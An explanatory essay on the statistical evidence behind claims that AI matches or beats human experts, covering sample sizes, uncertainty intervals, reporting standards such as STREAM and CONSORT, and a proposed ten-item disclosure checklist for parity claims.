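*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader. In most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. In the final experiment, they decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. There were far fewer human persuaders than participants.

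| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 1,108 | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 993 | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers, on policy | 19 | 975 | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
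| Professional canvassers, on donations | 18 | 1,020 | 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) |

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many participants as their budget, timeline and survey pool allowed, rather than using a power calculation. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, which was ample for comparing averages. The interval for the debaters implies 80% power to detect a lead as small as about 2 points.

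Having only 56 debaters hardly weakens this result, because persuaders within a group differed little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between them, which adds only 0.1 points to the standard error for the debaters. Even if the true standard deviation between canvassers were 3 points, the interval for the AI's lead over them on policy would still run from about 3.8 to 8.0 points.

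The sample of canvassers is narrower than it appears in the table. The study had 295 human persuaders in total, so only 20 different people can have been canvassers, and 17 of them must have taken part in both experiments. All of them came from one fundraising firm, so their conversations can't show how firms differ, however many there were.

The evidence that AI beats the best persuaders is less direct. Each debater had about 18 conversations before coaching, so the standard error of an individual's result could be nearly 6 points, more than the AI's average lead. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore shrank the individual estimates toward the group averages. The best estimate was still 4 points below the AI, and they calculated a less than 0.1% chance that a new persuader from any of these groups would beat it. That probability assumes that persuasiveness follows a normal curve, and 56 debaters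 are too few to confirm this at the extremes. Without shrinkage, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI. If everyone equalled the AI, chance alone would produce about 16, so persuaders as good as the AI must be rare, but a few could exist. Giving the top debaters a few hundred more conversations each would be a better test than recruiting more debaters.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The whole interval falls within 2 points of zero, a margin about half the size of the unrestricted AI's lead, so the study was large enough to support a tie by that standard.

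### The AIA Forecaster's live test

Most of the evidence in *AIA Forecaster* comes from questions whose answers were already known when the system made its forecasts. To rule out leaked answers, the researchers also ran it on open prediction markets in August 2025, without showing it the prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system's Brier score on them was 0.1002, compared with 0.1111 for the market. With only 64 markets, the researchers were "unable to statistically distinguish" the two.

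Their other results allow a rough estimate of how many markets they needed. On markets that were still open, the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 23 percentage points. Differences that large suggest that the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of around 0.15 across markets. With 64 markets, the standard error would then be 0.019, almost twice the lead of 0.011. Detecting a true lead of that size with 80% power would take about 1,500 markets, and more if several depended on the same event.

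The 64 markets were also the ones that closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, so they provide little evidence about longer-range questions. The test had no human forecasters. Even with 1,500 markets, it would have compared the system only with a market price, so the claim about superforecasters would still depend on the older questions.

### Cost and economical designs

Human work is usually the largest expense. At TasteVal's average of $9,123 per human attempt, the 940 tasks needed to claim that AI "matches" experts would cost about $8.6 million, and the 1,880 needed for a claim about experts in general would cost about $17 million. For projects that take an expert a week or more, most laboratories can afford to test only for large differences.

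Giving each expert only some of the tasks can save money. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), people in ForecastBench's human baseline each answered a random 20 of 200 questions. Radiology studies divide up scans in the same way. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) planned for four readers with 160 separate cases each, to show that a model judges MRI images much as people do. Dividing the cases makes good use of the readers' time, but four readers are enough only if they are similarly skilled. The study aimed for a standard error of 1.55 points, and with four readers, a standard deviation of 3.1 points between them would produce that much error on its own.

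Experts can also concentrate on the most informative tasks. Suppose a pilot shows that 60% of tasks are routine and the rest are hard, with disagreement rates of 5% and 67.5%. The overall rate is still 30%. If experts attempt about 200 routine tasks and 470 hard ones, and the analyst weights the results back to the original 60:40 mix, these 670 tasks give the same precision as 940 chosen at random. The weighting is essential. If the AI ties with the experts on routine tasks and trails by 10 points on hard ones, the overall gap is 4 points, but an analyst who dropped the routine tasks would report 10.

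When checking answers takes the most work, researchers can check only the cases where the AI and the expert disagree. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a fertility trial in which women had two different tests for blocked fallopian tubes. The researchers randomly assigned which result would guide treatment only when the two disagreed. Similarly, if an AI and a physician give the same diagnosis in 60% of 940 cases, both are right or both are wrong in each of those cases, so a specialist panel has to settle only the other 376. This gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in accuracy, though it doesn't show how often either is right.

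### When a small sample is enough

A claim needs far fewer tasks and experts when the gap between the AI and the experts is large. If the AI gets 90% of tasks right, experts get 50%, and their errors are independent, the formula gives 17 tasks for 80% power to show that the AI is better. The normal approximation is unreliable with so few tasks, but 30 would be plenty. In Microsoft's earlier diagnosis study, where the AI led by about 60 points, five randomly chosen physicians would have been enough instead of 21.

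Researchers can end up justifying too small a study by assuming a large gap between humans and AI. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), which compares how well people and AI models reason about other minds, calculated that 13 participants per group would be enough if the difference was large. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many. The study tested 172 people, so it did not depend on that assumption. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision, instead of the one the researcher hopes to report. A company that would replace its accountants for a 2-point improvement needs about a hundred times as many test tasks as one that would do so only for 20 points.

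## What a report of expert parity should disclose

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models judge their own confidence, took its human baseline from one volunteer. That person answered all 200 questions in a single session, with internet access and exactly one minute per question. One person working under that time limit is a poor basis for claims about people in general, but readers can see the problem because the paper describes the conditions. Many reports give only a human score, so readers can't tell whether it came from one person or a hundred.

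### What existing standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Three of its criteria concern human baselines, and each sets a minimum requirement and a requirement for full credit.

| | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the researchers recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
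| Scores | A summary such as the average | An interval, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | Incentives, time actually spent, and problems such as poor motivation |

A developer that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison, such as expert opinion on which scores would be worrying.

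STREAM's minimum requires an interval for the AI's score. An interval for the experts' score is needed only for full credit, so a report can meet the minimum while treating the human score as exact. No criterion requires an interval for the gap between the two. In the standard's invented example, a model scores 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%) and 15 experts average 62% (51.7% to 72.3%). If the errors are independent, the model is 14.7 points behind, with an interval from about 3 to 26. That interval excludes zero, so the model is worse than the experts, although the overlap between their separate intervals could suggest that they are level. A regulator still could not rule out that the model is within five points of the experts.

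Several of STREAM's items draw on *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a 2025 position paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues. They reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that current methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough for reliable comparisons with AI. Their checklist covers how to design, carry out and report a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues cite the paper's advice to choose the number of participants with a power calculation, and its warnings about biased recruitment and about giving people a shortened test.

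Medicine has had similar checklists since the 1990s. Under the 2003 STARD checklist for diagnostic tests, papers should report the number, training and expertise of the people who read the results. CONSORT, the checklist for randomized trials, has an extension for noninferiority trials that covers the margin and the reason for choosing it. Another extension, CONSORT-AI, includes the version of the AI and an analysis of its errors. These checklists cover much of what a parity claim should disclose. A medical journal can send back a paper that ignores them, but nobody outside an AI company can send back its launch post.

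A report of expert parity should state whether any interval it gives describes accuracy on the benchmark's questions or on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

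Keller and colleagues also fitted a model that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI system. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimated difficulty for 22 AI models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers assigned. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or people and AI may find different questions hard. The second explanation would make it less useful to give both the same questions.

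In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) states that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". It also tells evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. Such a record would show how many setups they had tried. But the guidance excludes assessing professional-level ability and interpreting results, and a parity claim involves both.

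### What reports leave out

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests of answering questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for participants.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these tests. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds, 13 of 20 AI models outscored them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, only six did. An 80-millisecond glimpse is extreme, but more ordinary choices also had large effects. People's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when they chose from the original answer options instead of just two.

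The published human score on the V\* test is 98.95%, but participants in the new study never averaged more than 60.6%. The new study used only a sample of the questions and did not let people zoom in on small details. Without a fuller description of the original test, it is hard to tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published AI results. When they grouped these by model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result. The outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had supplied none. Most of the missing settings were the model's temperature and maximum answer length, which matter less for a parity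 claim than who the experts were.

More troubling, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold doesn't allow for sampling error, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

Developers' safety reports have had similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. All three included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labeled intervals. None of the three stated which results would have changed its conclusions.

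The version of the test mattered too. OpenAI's o3 and o1 models both scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to pick a single correct answer. When the test's developer asked for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, they compared experts who had taken the harder version with a model that had taken the easier one, which favors the model. The chart's caption discloses this, so readers can allow for it.

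None of these audits counted how often launch documents from 2026 describe their experts. OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra is one example of current practice. On ARC-AGI-3, it quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt describing the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but does not explain that the people in that comparison were members of the public. The post lists about 40 results for the model and gives no interval for any of those in the text or tables.

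The post also states that each score is the model's highest across its effort settings, but it does not give the number of settings. Readers therefore cannot estimate how much luck raised the best score. The setting with the most effort does not always score highest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally stated that the model did best on one test at maximum effort, and a correction two days later changed this to high effort.

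OpenAI gives more information about test setups in its footnotes. For example, it says that a new cybersecurity test has 20 items, some of which may be impossible to solve. It also says that a limit on the number of turns had held down the earlier model's score, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5% with looser limits. Knowing the number of items, a reader can work out that Astra's 39% has an interval of very roughly 20% to 60%.

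News reports usually disclose less. According to Fortune (2025), GPT-5.2 "met or exceeded human expert performance" 70.9% of the time on GDPval. A model exactly as good as the experts would be expected to get the same score if 42% of the comparisons were ties. That many ties is unlikely, but stating the share of ties would have settled the question in a few words.

Outside checks often come too late to affect the headlines. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that developers themselves report most scores for leading models and that independent verification takes weeks to months. Developers can still correct their own documents quickly. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a dated note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It could correct a parity claim in the same way.

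### A disclosure for parity claims

The following ten items would let a reader check most parity claims.

1. **The claim.** Name the exact model version, the kind of expert, the kind of task and the dates of the tests. A claim about "AI" and "experts" is too vague for anyone to show that it is wrong.
2. **The experts.** Give their number, qualifications and experience, how the researchers recruited them, and whom they excluded. GPT-4's rank on the bar exam depended heavily on who was in the comparison group.
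3. **The experts' conditions.** Describe their time, tools, pay and access to AI, and how these differed from the AI's conditions. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, physicians who could use reference works scored much higher than those who could not.
4. **The tasks.** State how many there were, where they came from, how many share a patient, company or text, and whether the AI could have seen them in training. Related tasks provide less information than unrelated ones. One sample task shows readers what the test demands.
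5. **The AI's setup.** List its tools, prompts, memory and effort setting, the number of runs, and how the researchers combined them. The setup can matter more than sampling error, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.
6. **The scoring.** Explain who checked the answer key. If people or models judged the work, report how often they agreed, whether they knew which work was the AI's, and the shares of wins, ties and losses. A larger sample does not correct a biased judge.
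7. **The gap and its interval.** Explain how the researchers calculated the interval and whether it covers new tasks, new experts or both. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that overconfident intervals can lead a user to deploy the worse of two models.
8. **The margin.** Give the largest deficit that counts as matching, the reason for it, and a link to a dated plan. The date shows that the researchers did not fit the margin to the results. For a dangerous capability, this item should give the deficit that the developer has to demonstrate.
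9. **Everything tried.** Count the models, prompts, settings and looks at the data, including unpublished ones, and explain how the headline result was chosen. Nobody can correct for attempts they don't know about.
10. **The detailed results.** Publish each expert's and the AI's marks on each task, or name an outside group that has checked them, and state who paid for the study. Readers need the marks to calculate a paired interval.

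The first, seventh and eighth items belong in the announcement itself because they determine which claims are justified. The others can go on a linked page.

### Rewriting a headline

Alexander's claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement. With the August data from the institute's benchmark, a fuller version would be:

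By August 2026, Cassi AI's system had done slightly better on prediction-market questions than the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who had answered 57 earlier questions in July 2024. After adjusting for question difficulty, the system's Brier score was 0.005 better, with a 95% interval from 0.020 worse to 0.029 better. That interval is too wide to show that the system is at most 0.0085 worse than the superforecasters.

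The margin of 0.0085, half the superforecasters' earlier lead, is only an illustration, because nobody set it before the results came in. A new round of human forecasts would let researchers set a margin in advance.

Few newspapers would print all of that. A headline could be "Top AI forecaster about level with 2024 superforecasters, but a match is unproven". The article could then express the uncertainty as more than a year and a half of AI progress in either direction, at the recent rate, because that means more to most readers than a Brier score.

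### Showing uncertainty on leaderboards

Xu and colleagues recommend publishing rank intervals, tiers and corrected scores beside the raw ranking. With a rank interval, a leaderboard can print "1st to 5th" instead of "4th". Corrected scores are especially useful when comparing a model with a human baseline, because a small correction can reverse their order.

Tiers are the easiest of these to read, but their boundaries can mislead. Suppose three models have rank intervals of 1 to 3, 2 to 5 and 4 to 7. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, the first two models form the top tier because they share ranks 2 and 3, and the third model starts a new one. But the second and third models' intervals overlap too, at ranks 4 and 5. A reader who saw only the tiers might think the data clearly separated those two models. Showing the rank intervals as well would prevent that misreading.

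Charts of AI progress usually show the expert baseline as a thin line, but a band as wide as the baseline's uncertainty interval would be more accurate. Such a band for Mercor's accountants would show that any of several models might have been the first to overtake them.

### Unread intervals, secret tests and small budgets

One objection to these proposals is that most readers ignore intervals. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and found that policy staff had little time for technical details and wanted clear conclusions. The default view of their website therefore uses plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The interviewees generally liked the site, but no systematic study has yet tested how well it works.

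An interval can help even people who never read it, if it affects how the claim is worded. If the interval includes a tie, the headline should not use the word "beats". Publishing the interval also lets journalists, customers and competitors check the wording against it.

The need for secrecy is a more serious concern about disclosure. Details of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and publishing a test's questions lets developers train on them. But the number of experts, their qualifications and the uncertainty interval for the gap between the AI and the experts seldom reveal anything dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend sharing dangerous details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust the body, so it should have no stake in the result.

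Outsiders can also run the test. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a voluntary program in which NIST tests models on data their developers have not seen. Its first three tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A similar program could keep expert-written questions secret while publishing the experts' and models' results.

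A fixed minimum sample size would favor rich laboratories, which can afford more experts. Disclosure costs far less than recruiting dozens of professionals, and a small laboratory that tested five experts can report a wide interval and make a modest claim. The paperwork is still a burden, and Reuel and colleagues note that similar forms have rarely been widely adopted. Their software fills in much of the record from published sources, but it cannot recover the number of experts if that was never published.

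Shared baselines would help smaller laboratories more than large ones. Kang and colleagues plan to release their participants' answers and the software for their experiment, so that others can cheaply compare new models with the same people. Public funders could pay for similar collections of expert work. The requirement to report everything tried would probably burden large laboratories most, since they can afford to test the most versions of a model before choosing which score to publish.
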